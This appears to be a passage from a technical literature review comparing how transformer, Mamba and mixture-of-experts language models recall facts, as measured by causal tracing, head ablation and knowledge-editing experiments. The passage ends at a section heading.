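In *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran causal tracing on Qwen2.5-7B with 1,000 prompts. Attention outputs had their largest effects in roughly layers 1–5, at the middle and last subject tokens. MLP outputs had strong effects in the middle layers, especially at the last subject token. This supports the claim that early attention matters in Qwen.

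They also estimated how much each kind of layer contributed, measuring how far restoration brought back the logit difference between the right answer and a common wrong one:

attention share = (sum over attention layers) / (sum over attention layers + sum over MLP layers)

Liu and colleagues used these measurements to set the attention share at 0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.1 for Mistral-7B. Attention therefore has three times as much weight in Qwen as in Mistral, but even in Qwen the MLP layers have more than twice the weight of attention. These figures are rough because neighbouring layers can restore much of the same information, which the sums count repeatedly.

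Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, come closer to contradicting the Qwen result. They traced up to 1,209 facts per model, using only facts the model recalled correctly, and restored ten layers at a time. In both LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the main site at the last subject token was in early-to-middle MLP layers. Qwen also had an early attention contribution, which they describe as secondary. They found the early MLP effect in LLaMA-2-7B and GPT-2 Medium too.

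The results on Qwen can be compared directly:

| Study | Qwen model | Early attention | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choe and colleagues | 2.5, 1.5B | large effect when restored or zeroed, small when severed | large effect when severed |
| Liu and colleagues | 2.5, 7B | clear peak, 0.3 of the total weight | 0.7 of the total weight |
| Park and Jo | 2.5, 7B | secondary site | main site |

All three studies find that early attention contributes to factual recall in Qwen2.5, but the two later ones do not find that it matters more than the MLP layers. Differences in model size, prompts and the number of layers restored together could explain some of the disagreement. Ryu and colleagues' removal experiments also show that Qwen2.5-7B depends on its MLP layers.

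Editing results so far give little reason to follow Choe and colleagues' recommendation that methods for editing facts in Qwen should target attention more than MLP layers. When Park and Jo inserted 500 new facts at once by editing only four MLP layers, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer for all 500 and LLaMA-3-8B for 494.

Liu and colleagues edited attention and MLP layers together. With 500 edits on a question-answering dataset, this raised the success rate from 91.1% to 92.1% in Qwen and from 83.6% to 86.2% in Mistral, compared with MEMIT, which edits only MLP layers. The gain was larger in Mistral, where attention had carried less weight in the tracing results, although Qwen also had less room to improve. Hase and colleagues showed that the best place to edit a fact is not necessarily where the model recalls it, so these results tell us more about which layers to edit than about how the models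 recall facts.

There is less evidence from newer models. *ACE* (2025), a paper on editing facts that a model must combine in several steps, reports that both attention and MLP layers store knowledge in GPT-J and Qwen3-8B. This does not fit a sharp divide between GPT and Qwen. Zeroing the 1% of neurons that scored highest for a group of related facts lowered accuracy on that group by over 90% in both models. Zeroing a random 1% lowered it by 9.47% in GPT-J and 8.19% in Qwen3-8B. The larger drop is therefore unlikely to come only from the number of neurons zeroed, but the comparison does not separate attention from MLP layers. None of these studies repeats the contrast in Gemma.

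### A clue from diffusion models

Park and Jo also tested masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens over several steps instead of predicting the next one, and let every token attend to the whole input. One of them, Dream, started from Qwen2.5's weights and was then trained to generate text this way. It has the same secondary attention contribution as Qwen. LLaDA, which has a LLaMA-style design but was trained from scratch, does not clearly show this contribution in their tracing. The pattern in Qwen therefore seems to persist after a substantial change in how the model generates text, much as it does after distillation.

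A finer experiment on LLaDA shows how attention and MLP layers can work together. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) hid the subject behind mask tokens and restored different outputs at those positions. Restoring early MLP outputs alone scored 0.917, and restoring attention outputs alone never scored above 0.389. Restoring the attention output of layer 0 and the MLP outputs of layers 1–8 together scored 0.943, about the same as restoring both kinds of output throughout layers 0–8 (0.936). Restoring only the layer 0 attention output or only the layer 1–8 MLP outputs scored lower.

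The Qwen results would make sense if Qwen worked the same way as LLaDA, with one early attention layer supplying information and the next MLP layers doing most of the processing. The LLaDA experiment does not show that Qwen works this way, and it suggests that early attention also has a role outside the Qwen family. Repeating the experiment in Qwen2.5, restoring attention and MLP layers separately and then together, would test the explanation directly.

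### Architecture or training data

Choe and colleagues looked for a design feature that could explain why the models differ. Grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their inputs, was one candidate. They also compared the width of the MLP layers, the number of heads and the vocabulary:

| Model | MLP width | Heads per layer | Attention | Vocabulary | Main site reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
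| GPT-2 XL | 6,400 | 25 | standard | 50,257 | MLP |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 8,192 | 32 | grouped-query | 128,256 | MLP |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 14,336 | 32 | grouped-query | 128,256 | MLP |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8,960 | 12 | grouped-query | 151,936 | attention |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 13,824 | 40 | grouped-query | 152,064 | attention |

Grouped-query attention alone can't explain the pattern, because the LLaMA models use it too. Neither can MLP width, since LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B have similar widths but different main sites. The number of heads per layer doesn't distinguish the families either, because the Qwen models have both the fewest and the most. Qwen's vocabulary is only about a fifth larger than LLaMA's, and all the models build their vocabularies with the same general method. Choe and colleagues conclude that no single feature accounts for the pattern and that it probably depends on interactions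 between design and training.

The table cannot show which interactions matter. Its five models come from only three families, and models in the same family share much of their design and training. Qwen differs from LLaMA in its vocabulary, many details of its design, the content, order and amount of its training text, and the settings of its training run. Any of these differences could change how a model divides factual recall between attention and MLP layers.

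Testing more released models would not solve this problem, because each developer changes many of these things together. Even a feature found in every Qwen model and no others might only accompany the real cause. The distilled models and Dream do not help separate the explanations either, since they inherited both Qwen's architecture and its trained weights.

A controlled experiment would train small models from scratch. One pair could have the same data, tokenizer and training settings but differ in one feature of their attention layers, while another pair could have identical designs but different training text. Training each model from several random starting points would show how much the results vary by chance. Venkatesh (2026) acknowledges the same limitation in *Architecture, Not Scale*, which compares Pythia and Qwen2.5, and calls for matched models with and without grouped-query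 attention.

### Controls for the early attention result

Choe and colleagues measured how zeroing early attention affects words related to the subject, but not how it affects unrelated abilities. Testing unrelated abilities is the most important missing control. An early attention layer may help the model read any name or phrase, and zeroing it would then damage many abilities besides recall. Venkatesh found that in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, heads in the first layer dominate both factual recall and prompts about Mary and John, where the answer is in the text.

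Replacing the zeroed outputs with averages over many subjects would also be a useful check, because later layers may rely on a part of Qwen's early attention output that is the same for every subject.

The objects rate also needs a baseline, because Wikipedia paragraphs contain many words and a token counts as a match if it is similar enough to any of them. Scoring the model's words for the Space Needle against paragraphs about LeBron James would show how many matches occur by chance. If zeroing attention lowered both scores by the same amount, the drop would reflect a general change in the model's output, not a loss of knowledge about the Space Needle.

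The restoration test needs a different check because it used only noise. Zhang and Nanda found that swapping the subject for another one nearly removed the MLP peak in GPT-2 XL, so swapping subjects might also change the balance between attention and MLP layers in Qwen.

An experimenter could test whether early attention is specific to recall by zeroing the same five layers at the last token of a name in two kinds of prompt. One would ask for a fact about the person, and the other would only require Qwen to repeat the name. If Qwen could still repeat the name but not recall the fact, that would be strong evidence that early attention has a special role in recall. If it failed at both, it would be more likely that these layers help Qwen recognise whom the prompt is about.

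## Comparing individual heads across model sizes and attention designs

A layer can contain dozens of attention heads, and a model might rely on only a few of them for recall. Since a head's index in one model doesn't identify a matching head in a separately trained model, researchers check whether each model has heads with the same role, such as copying a name to the last token. They can also check whether each model depends on a similarly small number of heads, whatever those heads do.

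### Small and large Pythia models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) present evidence that roles recur as models grow. They looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, all trained on the same dataset. In the four tasks, the models had to choose the right name (as in the prompts about Mary and John), the right pronoun, the right verb form or a later year. None of the tasks tested factual recall.

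For the prompts about names, they worked out a circuit with three steps in Pythia-160M. Some heads detect which name appears twice, and others use that information to steer attention away from it. A last group copies the remaining name to the output or lowers the logit of the repeated one. To see whether each step was still important in larger models and at other points in training, they computed:

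importance = effect of ablating the heads with the expected role / effect of ablating everything that could influence the same step

The ratio was above 70% for the last group and generally above 50% for the others, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Small differences arose because the larger models used an extra kind of head to detect the repeated name.

The procedure stayed much the same, but the individual heads carrying it out changed. One head in Pythia-160M began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped at about 30 billion, but the model could still do the task because other heads took over. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with a correlation between model size and number of components of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that these findings may not hold outside Pythia or on harder tasks.

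### Grouped-query attention

In standard attention, each head has its own queries, keys and values. The queries and keys determine the head's attention weights, and the head adds up the values in proportion to those weights. The model keeps all the keys and values in memory while it generates text. Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several query heads share one set of keys and values. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 query heads in each layer but only 4 sets of keys and values, so 7 heads share each set.

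Heads in the same group can still behave differently, because each has its own queries and output weights. Suppose two heads share values of 2 for "Space" and 10 for "Needle". If the first head gives these tokens attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it produces 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8. If the second gives them 0.2 and 0.8, it produces 8.4.

When heads share values, "removing a head" can mean two things. Zeroing the second head's output leaves the first head at 2.8, but zeroing the shared values sets both heads' outputs to zero. With standard attention, the two interventions are equivalent.

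### Counting heads in Pythia and Qwen2.5

Venkatesh argues that grouped-query attention concentrates a task in far fewer heads, and that this matters more than a model's size. The study compares three sizes of Pythia, which uses standard attention, with three sizes of Qwen2.5, which uses grouped-query attention. Its 493 factual prompts, such as "The chemical symbol for gold is" ("Au") and "Sushi originated in" ("Japan"), cover ten subjects and have one-token answers.

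For each model, Venkatesh ablated heads one after another, starting with the most important, until the model had lost 80% of its accuracy. One version of the test used all the facts that the model knew. The other used only the facts known to all three models in the family, to keep difficulty constant across sizes:

| Model | Query heads in model | Facts known | Ablations needed, all known facts | Ablations needed, shared facts |
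|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 91 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 265 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 357 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 267 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 299 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 330 | 1 | 1 |

On shared facts, the Pythia models needed 50 to 135 head ablations, while the Qwen models needed one. The result for the smallest Pythia model provides little evidence about a circuit, because 135 heads are 94% of its total.

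The table may also be wrong about Qwen2.5-0.5B. Venkatesh writes at one point that all three Qwen models needed one ablation, and at another that this model needed eight. Eight seems more plausible, because even removing every head in layers 0 and 4, which contain the model's most important heads for recall, only reduced its accuracy from about 54% to 12.7%, a relative drop of about 77%. Venkatesh describes a "phase transition" between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, where recall collapses to a single bottleneck. But if the smallest model also needs only one ablation, only the bottleneck's location changes. Either way, three model sizes are too few to distinguish a sudden transition from ordinary differences between models.

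### How much of the gap comes from the counting

One ablation in Qwen seems to remove a whole group of heads. Venkatesh explains that ablating one set of keys and values disables every query head that shares it. The results for the Mary and John prompts are consistent with this explanation. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the five highest-scoring heads are heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, which all belong to the same group. In each of the other two Qwen models, the top five also come from one group.

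If so, a single ablation removes 6 query heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7 in the other two. Pythia would then depend on fewer query heads than Qwen on the prompts about names, where Pythia needed two to five ablations. So would the largest Pythia model on all its known facts, with 4 heads in Pythia-6.9B and 7 in Qwen2.5-7B. On shared facts, Pythia would still need many more query heads than Qwen.

However, the shared facts differ between the families. Pythia has only 84, because its smallest model recalls so few facts, while Qwen has 230. Pythia's shared facts are therefore unusually easy. In Pythia-6.9B, the average logit gap, which measures the model's margin in favor of the right answer, was 1.10 on shared facts and 0.65 on all known facts. Because of this larger margin, making the model get shared facts wrong would take more ablations, even if it used the same heads for all known facts.

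The difference in difficulty could explain why Pythia-6.9B needs 4 ablations in one test and 93 in the other. An 80% loss on 357 facts is about 286 facts, and 273 of the 357 were not in the shared set. Ablating the four heads could therefore remove nearly all of these harder facts and leave most of the easier shared ones.

Venkatesh also concludes that Qwen's circuits are more stable, because the same heads matter in both tests. But Qwen's two sets of facts are much more alike than Pythia's. The shared facts make up 70% of those that Qwen2.5-7B knows, compared with 24% for Pythia-6.9B.

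In Pythia-6.9B, removing all the heads in layer 16 reportedly reduced accuracy on known facts by 100%, but removing the heads in any single layer reduced accuracy on shared facts by no more than 30%. The shared facts are a subset of the known facts, so these results can't both be right if accuracy is defined the same way in each. The first result would also mean that Pythia has a bottleneck much like Qwen's.

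Besides the differences in training that Venkatesh acknowledges, the two families received different prompts. Pythia completed ordinary sentences, while Qwen was prompted in a question-and-answer format. A head that helps Qwen process this format could look essential for recall.

### The bottleneck in layer 0

In Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, the heads that matter most for recall are in layer 0, the first layer. According to the text, removing one group of these heads lowered accuracy by 97.2% in the smaller model and 92.8% in the larger. A table gives the same two figures for removing every head in the layer, so it is unclear which experiment the figures describe.

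The same groups also matter for the Mary and John prompts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, head 6 of layer 0 is the top head for both tasks. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top heads are heads 0 and 1, which share their keys and values. Ablating the top head for the name prompts lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong name by 175% in the smaller model, which then gave the wrong name the higher logit, and by 90% in the larger model.

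The simplest explanation is that these groups help the model read its input, and that removing them damages almost everything it does. In Venkatesh's controls, removing a random head from a middle layer did not harm performance on the names, and removing heads from other layers did not harm recall. But Xu's random removals in OLMo 1B showed that the first layer can be unusually fragile. A better control would remove other groups from layer 0 of Qwen, then test the model on simple grammar or on copying a word.

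### Facts against copied falsehoods

A second line of work tests whether a few heads can change a model's answer. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement followed by the start of the same sentence, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from its weights. GPT-2 small favoured the false answer on 96% of 10,000 prompts made from CounterFact.

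They computed how much each head adds to the logits of the two answers, and found that the heads favouring the true answer mostly work by lowering the logit of the false one. To strengthen such a head, they multiplied the attention from the last token to "Google" by a constant α:

new attention weight = α × old attention weight

The scaling by α happens after softmax, so the other attention weights stay the same. If a head normally lowers the logit of "Google" by 0.5, setting α = 5 makes it lower that logit by 2.5. The model may then answer "Apple" even though nothing has raised the logit of "Apple".

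Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the work in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B and extended it to Llama 3.1 8B. They confirmed that in the first two models a small number of heads have most of the influence. With α = 5 for two heads in GPT-2 small, the share of true answers rose from 5.0% to 46.2%. (They call this "ablation", although it strengthens the heads.)

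Llama 3.1 8B was much harder to change. Only one head strongly favoured the false answer. Switching off its attention to that answer, or multiplying by five the attention of the two heads that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%.

Dotsinski and colleagues suggest that Llama may spread the same function over more heads, or that the method may have picked the wrong heads. The method scores heads by their direct contribution to the logits, so it misses heads that affect the logits through later layers. It may have missed such heads in Llama, where the first 15 layers contributed almost nothing directly and the last layer supplied about half of the final logits for both answers. Patching each head in turn would help distinguish the two explanations.

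### Prompts that contain the true answer

Dotsinski and colleagues also checked the original data. Ortu and colleagues had reported keeping only facts that the model completed correctly when there was no false statement, but the right answer was the top prediction for 9,137 of the 10,000 Pythia prompts and only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts. The reproduction therefore used newly filtered sets of 6,098 prompts for GPT-2 small, 10,697 for Pythia and 13,120 for Llama.

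A more serious problem is that many prompts contain the true answer. More than half of the original GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers. Nearly all of these were about which company makes a product, and the product's name usually begins with the company's, as in "Honda Aviator", "Nintendo DS Lite" and "Microsoft Office 2007". A model can complete such prompts by copying a word from the subject, so they are poor tests of recall.

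Ortu and colleagues originally found that the true answer already had a raised logit at the subject's tokens in early layers, which looked like early MLP layers adding facts about the subject. The reproduction found this pattern for vehicles in GPT-2 small but not for arts and entertainment, where the subject rarely contains the answer. The early signal may therefore partly reflect the company's name appearing in the text.

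The two heads' influence also depended on the topic. After Dotsinski and colleagues strengthened the heads, GPT-2 small gave more true answers than false ones only for vehicles, computers, and internet and telecoms. Results were even weaker on a second dataset, MQuAKE, though only 228 of its prompts were usable.

Changing the wording had as large an effect as changing the heads. When the second sentence became a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"), GPT-2 small gave the true answer on 49.8% of prompts without any intervention. Strengthening the two heads raised this to 94.0%, or 64% if we include the roughly 1,400 of 4,329 prompts on which the model now gave neither the true nor the false answer. We would expect this many other answers if the heads suppress the false answer without helping the model recall the true one.

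### What Llama 3.1 implies for the claim about attention

Llama 3.1 8B uses grouped-query attention (Choe et al.), while Pythia uses standard attention. If Venkatesh's claim that sharing keys and values concentrates a task in one or two heads were true in general, those heads should be easy to find in Llama and have a large effect. Dotsinski and colleagues found the opposite, which counts against the claim as a general rule.

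Dotsinski and colleagues' findings don't refute the results for Qwen, because the experiments differ in ways that could hide a shared bottleneck. Venkatesh removed whole groups and found the largest effects in layer 0. Dotsinski and colleagues changed the attention of single query heads in late layers, which leaves the shared keys and values intact. Their task also measures how well a model resists copying a falsehood, so it only partly tests recall. A direct comparison would remove one group at a time from Llama 3.1 8B on Venkatesh's 493 facts.

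### Comparisons on tasks other than recall

Other studies compare heads across more model families, but none of their main tasks requires the model to recall facts from its weights. These studies can show how much heads vary between models in general.

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, asked six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?". They restored each head's output at the last token in a run where the two numbers had swapped places, and measured how much of the lost logit difference this recovered:

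| Model | Top head's layer | Top head | Second head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24 | 37% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17 | 32% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22 | 33% | 17% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 23% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25 | 8% | 7% |

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that Qwen models use a few distinct heads, while Llama and Gemma spread the computation over many. The numbers support this for Gemma but not for Llama, whose top head stands out from its second more clearly than Qwen2.5-7B's does. Their better evidence about Llama comes from the residual stream, which already separated "yes" from "no" prompts at layer 13, before the top head at layer 15. That head therefore seems to pass on or amplify an answer that earlier components had computed.

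The top head in Qwen2.5-7B is in layer 18 here, whereas Venkatesh found the bottleneck in layer 0. This difference would make sense if layer 0 does general work on the input, because swapping the numbers leaves most of that work unchanged, and restoring outputs only at the last token misses what layer 0 does at the number tokens.

Xu compared heads on four tasks in three models with about 1 billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. The method was to select heads by what they attend to, replace their outputs with averages, and compare the damage with that from random heads in the same layers. This table shows which heads mattered most, with the drop in accuracy in percentage points:

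| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | previous token (82) | repeated name (32) | right name (18) |
| Later year | starting year (69) | starting year (1) | previous token (6) |
| Next item in a sequence | current item (38) | current item (81) | previous token (58) |
| Which city a person lives in | right city (16) | previous token (32) | previous token (38) |

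All three models ranked the right name above the wrong one on nearly all of the Mary and John prompts, but each depended most on a different kind of head. Two of the results are less certain, because the 81-point drop in OLMo comes from heads in the fragile first layer, and the 16-point drop in Pythia appeared only after Xu excluded heads that mainly attend to the first token.

Xu found that replacing the heads that attend to the right name in Pythia 1B raised accuracy by 7 points. This seems to conflict with Tigges and colleagues, who found that heads copying the right name were central in the same model family. The results differ partly because Xu selected heads by attention alone, while Tigges and colleagues kept only those whose removal reduced the model's preference for the right name. Heads can also matter in combination. Accuracy fell by 53 points when Xu replaced both the heads that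 attend to the right name and those that attend to the repeated name.

Even in models with the same design, different heads can perform the same task. Xu cites six training runs of one small model that differed only in their random starting point, and the heads that continued repeated patterns differed between runs. Each released model usually comes from a single training run, so a difference between two of them may be partly due to chance.

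### Heads that read facts from documents

In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* (listed for ICML 2026), Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues tested heads that retrieve facts from a document. They built eight tasks from American companies' annual regulatory filings and used three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The answers were in the documents, so the tasks measure retrieval from the prompt, not recall from weights.

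In each model, the researchers ranked the heads for one task, removed the top ones and measured accuracy on all eight tasks. Removing the heads selected for one task usually lowered accuracy on the others too. This agrees with *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which found that circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers are rarely specific to a task.

They then compared the models in pairs. The damage from removing one task's heads in one model hardly predicted the damage from removing that task's heads in another (R² of 0.02 to 0.15, where 1 would be perfect prediction). Which tasks *suffered* when heads were removed was more consistent between models (R² of 0.18 to 0.59). Some tasks may be harder, so that any damage is enough to cause mistakes.

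In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) studied a similar ability in six larger models, all with grouped-query attention. The models had to find a relevant sentence in a long text and infer an answer it did not state word for word. The researchers disabled a head by replacing its query with an average, which leaves the shared keys and values available to the other heads in its group.

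In Qwen3-8B, disabling the top five heads lowered the score by only a fifth, from 0.401 to 0.321, even though the heads share keys and values. Disabling the top 50 lowered it to zero. This is further evidence that grouped-query attention does not always concentrate a task in one or two heads.

As a control, Gema and colleagues also tested recall from weights. With the retrieval heads disabled, the models did about as well as before at matching cities to countries and answering questions about well-known people. These models can therefore recall facts without most of the heads they need to find answers in a text.

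### The largest models tested

These comparisons of individual heads in factual recall cover only small models. Venkatesh tested models with up to 7 billion parameters, and Dotsinski and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion. Meng and colleagues traced recall in GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion, but they restored whole activations and layer outputs, not individual heads.

The largest models in which any of these studies disabled heads are Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, with 32 billion parameters each, where Gema and colleagues used recall only as a control. Venkatesh also cites a 2023 study of multiple-choice questions in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. The researchers could apply the standard methods at that size, but they only partly understood what the components they found did.

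## Testing state-space, mixture-of-experts and vision-language models

Nearly all the models so far have attention layers and ordinary MLP layers, so an experiment designed for GPT-2 XL could run on LLaMA or Qwen with few changes. Other designs need different tests. Mamba has neither attention heads nor MLP layers, and mixture-of-experts models split each MLP layer into many parts and run only a few at a time. Vision-language models keep the usual layers but may receive the subject as a picture instead of a name.

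### How Mamba carries information forward

Mamba is a state-space model, a kind of recurrent network. It keeps a running summary of the text, called the state, which has the same size however long the text is. For one number in the state, the update at token t is:

state(t) = A(t) × state(t−1) + B(t) × input(t)

output(t) = C(t) × state(t)

A sets how much of the old state remains, B how much of the current token enters it, and C how much of the state the model reads out. Mamba adjusts these values at every token, so some tokens can affect the state for longer than others. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", the word "of" comes five words after "Needle". If A stays at 0.9, then 0.9⁵ = 59% of what "Needle" added is still in the state at "of", compared with 0.001% if A stays at 0.1.

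Each layer is one block, which adds its output to the residual stream. The block processes each token's vector along two paths. On the first, a convolution mixes the vector with those of the tokens just before it, and the state-space step then adds information from older tokens. On the second, a gate processes the token on its own. The block multiplies the two results entry by entry and passes the product through an output matrix.

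### Tracing and editing facts in Mamba

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) ran causal tracing on Mamba-2.8b and on Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. They corrupted the subject by swapping it for another, such as Pelé for Michael Jordan, so their results do not depend on noise.

Across 400 facts, restoring Mamba's residual vector helped recover the answer at the same two sites as in GPT-style models: the last subject token in early-to-middle layers and the last prompt token in later layers. The shift between them was sharper than in Pythia. Up to layer 46, only restoring the vector at the subject had a strong effect. After that, restoring it at the last prompt token recovered the answer completely.

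Pythia and Mamba differed when Sharma and colleagues restored individual parts. In Pythia, MLP outputs had an effect at the subject but not at the end of the prompt. No part of Mamba's block showed that pattern strongly. The gate had more effect at the subject, but only a very weak one. State-space outputs mattered only at the end of the prompt, much like attention outputs in GPT models, while the block's full output mattered at both positions.

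They also severed each of the three parts separately. At the last subject token, before about layer 27, severing any one of them removed much of the effect. Severing the full output removed the most, partly because it also cut off the other two. Mamba and Pythia therefore seem to recall facts at similar positions, but these tests did not link Mamba's early site to one kind of component.

The editing results were similarly broad. ROME could change three matrices in each Mamba block: the one that feeds the state-space path, the one that feeds the gate, and the output matrix. On 2,000 CounterFact records, editing any of them worked in a range of early-to-middle layers, and editing the output matrix worked best. Edits to the gate and output matrices became less effective after about layer 43, close to where tracing found the switch to the last prompt token. As in transformers, a successful edit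 does not show which matrix held the original fact.

### Blocking information between tokens

Mamba has no exact counterpart to attention knockout, which Geva and colleagues used to stop one token from attending to another. Its state at "of" combines all the earlier tokens into a single mixture, and its convolution blends "Needle" with its neighbours before the state-space step.

Sharma and colleagues used a coarser ablation, replacing what a token feeds into the state-space path with an average over 10,000 tokens of other text. This hides the token from every later token, not just the last. Hiding the subject in ten consecutive layers did the most damage in the earliest layers, where the model has to combine the parts of a name, and around layers 43–48. Hiding the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered the answer's probability by up to 50% in early-to-middle layers.

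Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, found a more precise substitute. Written out in full, the state-space update gives the contribution of "Needle" to the output at "of" as one product:

C(of) × [A(is) × A(in) × A(the) × A(city) × A(of)] × B(Needle) × input(Needle)

In Mamba, the factor multiplying each input acts like an attention weight, so the researchers set it to zero. The resemblance to attention is closer in Mamba-2, a later version whose state-space layer is mathematically a form of attention without softmax. The intervention still differs from attention knockout, because removing one weight increases the others in a transformer but leaves them unchanged in Mamba. The convolution may also have passed some information about "Needle" to the next few tokens, and the intervention doesn't block that.

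Endy and colleagues tested 672 CounterFact facts that all the models in their main comparison completed correctly. They blocked the flow of information between tokens in nine layers at a time. Blocking the flow from the subject to the last token in layers somewhat past the middle made the answer less likely in Mamba-1, Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba and GPT-2. Llama 3 and Mistral showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that the subject's information takes a similar route in state-space models and transformers.

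GPT-2 depended on the relation's route most in the very early layers, and the Mamba models in later ones. This is consistent with the earlier effect that Sharma and colleagues found, because they hid the relation from all later tokens, including any that might pass it on. Blocking the first token, which does substantial damage in GPT-2, had little effect in Mamba.

In Mamba-1, blocking the last token's contribution to itself in the final nine layers raised the right answer's probability to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. Endy and colleagues don't explain this result, and it is hard to interpret. The right answer was already the top prediction for every fact, so anything that exaggerated the differences between the model's output probabilities would have this effect, even if it was unrelated to recall.

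They also separated the parts of the state that fade slowly from those that fade quickly. Blocking the slowest third had nearly the same effect as blocking everything, and blocking the fastest third had almost no effect. The arithmetic for A = 0.9 and A = 0.1 would predict this.

Many recent models are hybrids that combine attention with recurrence. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) gives Jamba, Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 as examples. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) ablated the attention layers of Jamba and RecurrentGemma, and their accuracy at finding information in the prompt fell to 0%. This result leaves open which layers of a hybrid model recall facts from its weights.

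### Why removing an expert is different

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and selects a few, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B selects 8 of 128 experts in each layer, and Mixtral selects 2 of 8. Some models also have a shared expert that runs on every token.

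An ordinary MLP layer always runs, so removing it always has an effect. In a mixture-of-experts model, removing an expert has an effect only if the router selected it, and that effect depends on what replaces the expert.

Suppose the router selects experts A and B with weights 0.6 and 0.4. At full weight, A would add 3 to the logit of "Seattle" and B would add 1, so the layer adds 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2. Expert C would add 2, but the router's score for it is only a quarter of B's. There are three ways to remove A:

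| After A is removed | Added to the logit | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| B keeps its weight of 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| B takes the full weight | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| The router selects C as well as B, with weights 0.2 and 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The first method measures A's contribution under the original routing. The last method allows routing to a substitute, so the measured loss also reflects any compensation by that substitute.

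Removing other components can also change the routing. In *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) suppressed one attention head in Qwen1.5-MoE, which reduced the average router weight of the top four experts by 54%. Ablating a head in such a model may therefore have an effect because it changes which experts run afterwards.

### From attribution to ablation

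Some claims about experts rest on attribution alone. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes its test on OLMoE, which runs 8 of 64 experts at a time, as causal, but the test measures direct contributions to a target word's logit without removing anything. In most cases, the chosen expert was among the top eight contributors in its layer. Since only eight experts run, any of them that raises the target word's logit will meet that standard.

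Li and colleagues followed attribution with ablation. For each relation, they found the 100 highest-scoring neurons, ranked experts by how many of these they contained, and blocked the top ones. They measured the mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 when the right answer is ranked first, 0.5 when it is second, and so on:

| Relation | Model | Intact | Top 5 blocked | Top 10 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
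| Country's capital | Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Country's capital | OLMoE | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Country's language | Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Country's language | OLMoE | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

They conclude that Qwen1.5-MoE is more robust because it has more layers and shared experts. The results for languages fit this, but on capitals Qwen lost 44% of its score and OLMoE only 24%. (The paper's abstract gives OLMoE's loss as 76%, apparently because the score fell *to* 0.76.) It is also unclear how much of the damage is specific to the selected experts, because there is no comparison with random ones.

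Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, compared the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE with OLMo-7B, an ordinary transformer from the same developer. They measured how often the right answer stayed among the model's top ten predictions. Masking the ten highest-scoring attention heads lowered this by less than 10% in OLMoE and about 50% in OLMo. Masking the top 1% of MLP neurons lowered it by about 35% in OLMoE and 96% in OLMo. Wang and colleagues infer that experts lead a model to spread its knowledge more widely. But the experts may not be the cause, because OLMo has twice as many layers and OLMoE was trained on twice as much text, with a different mix of data. Only two of the twelve relations tested were classed as factual, and the others included antonyms and stereotypes.

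### Experts that matter for one fact

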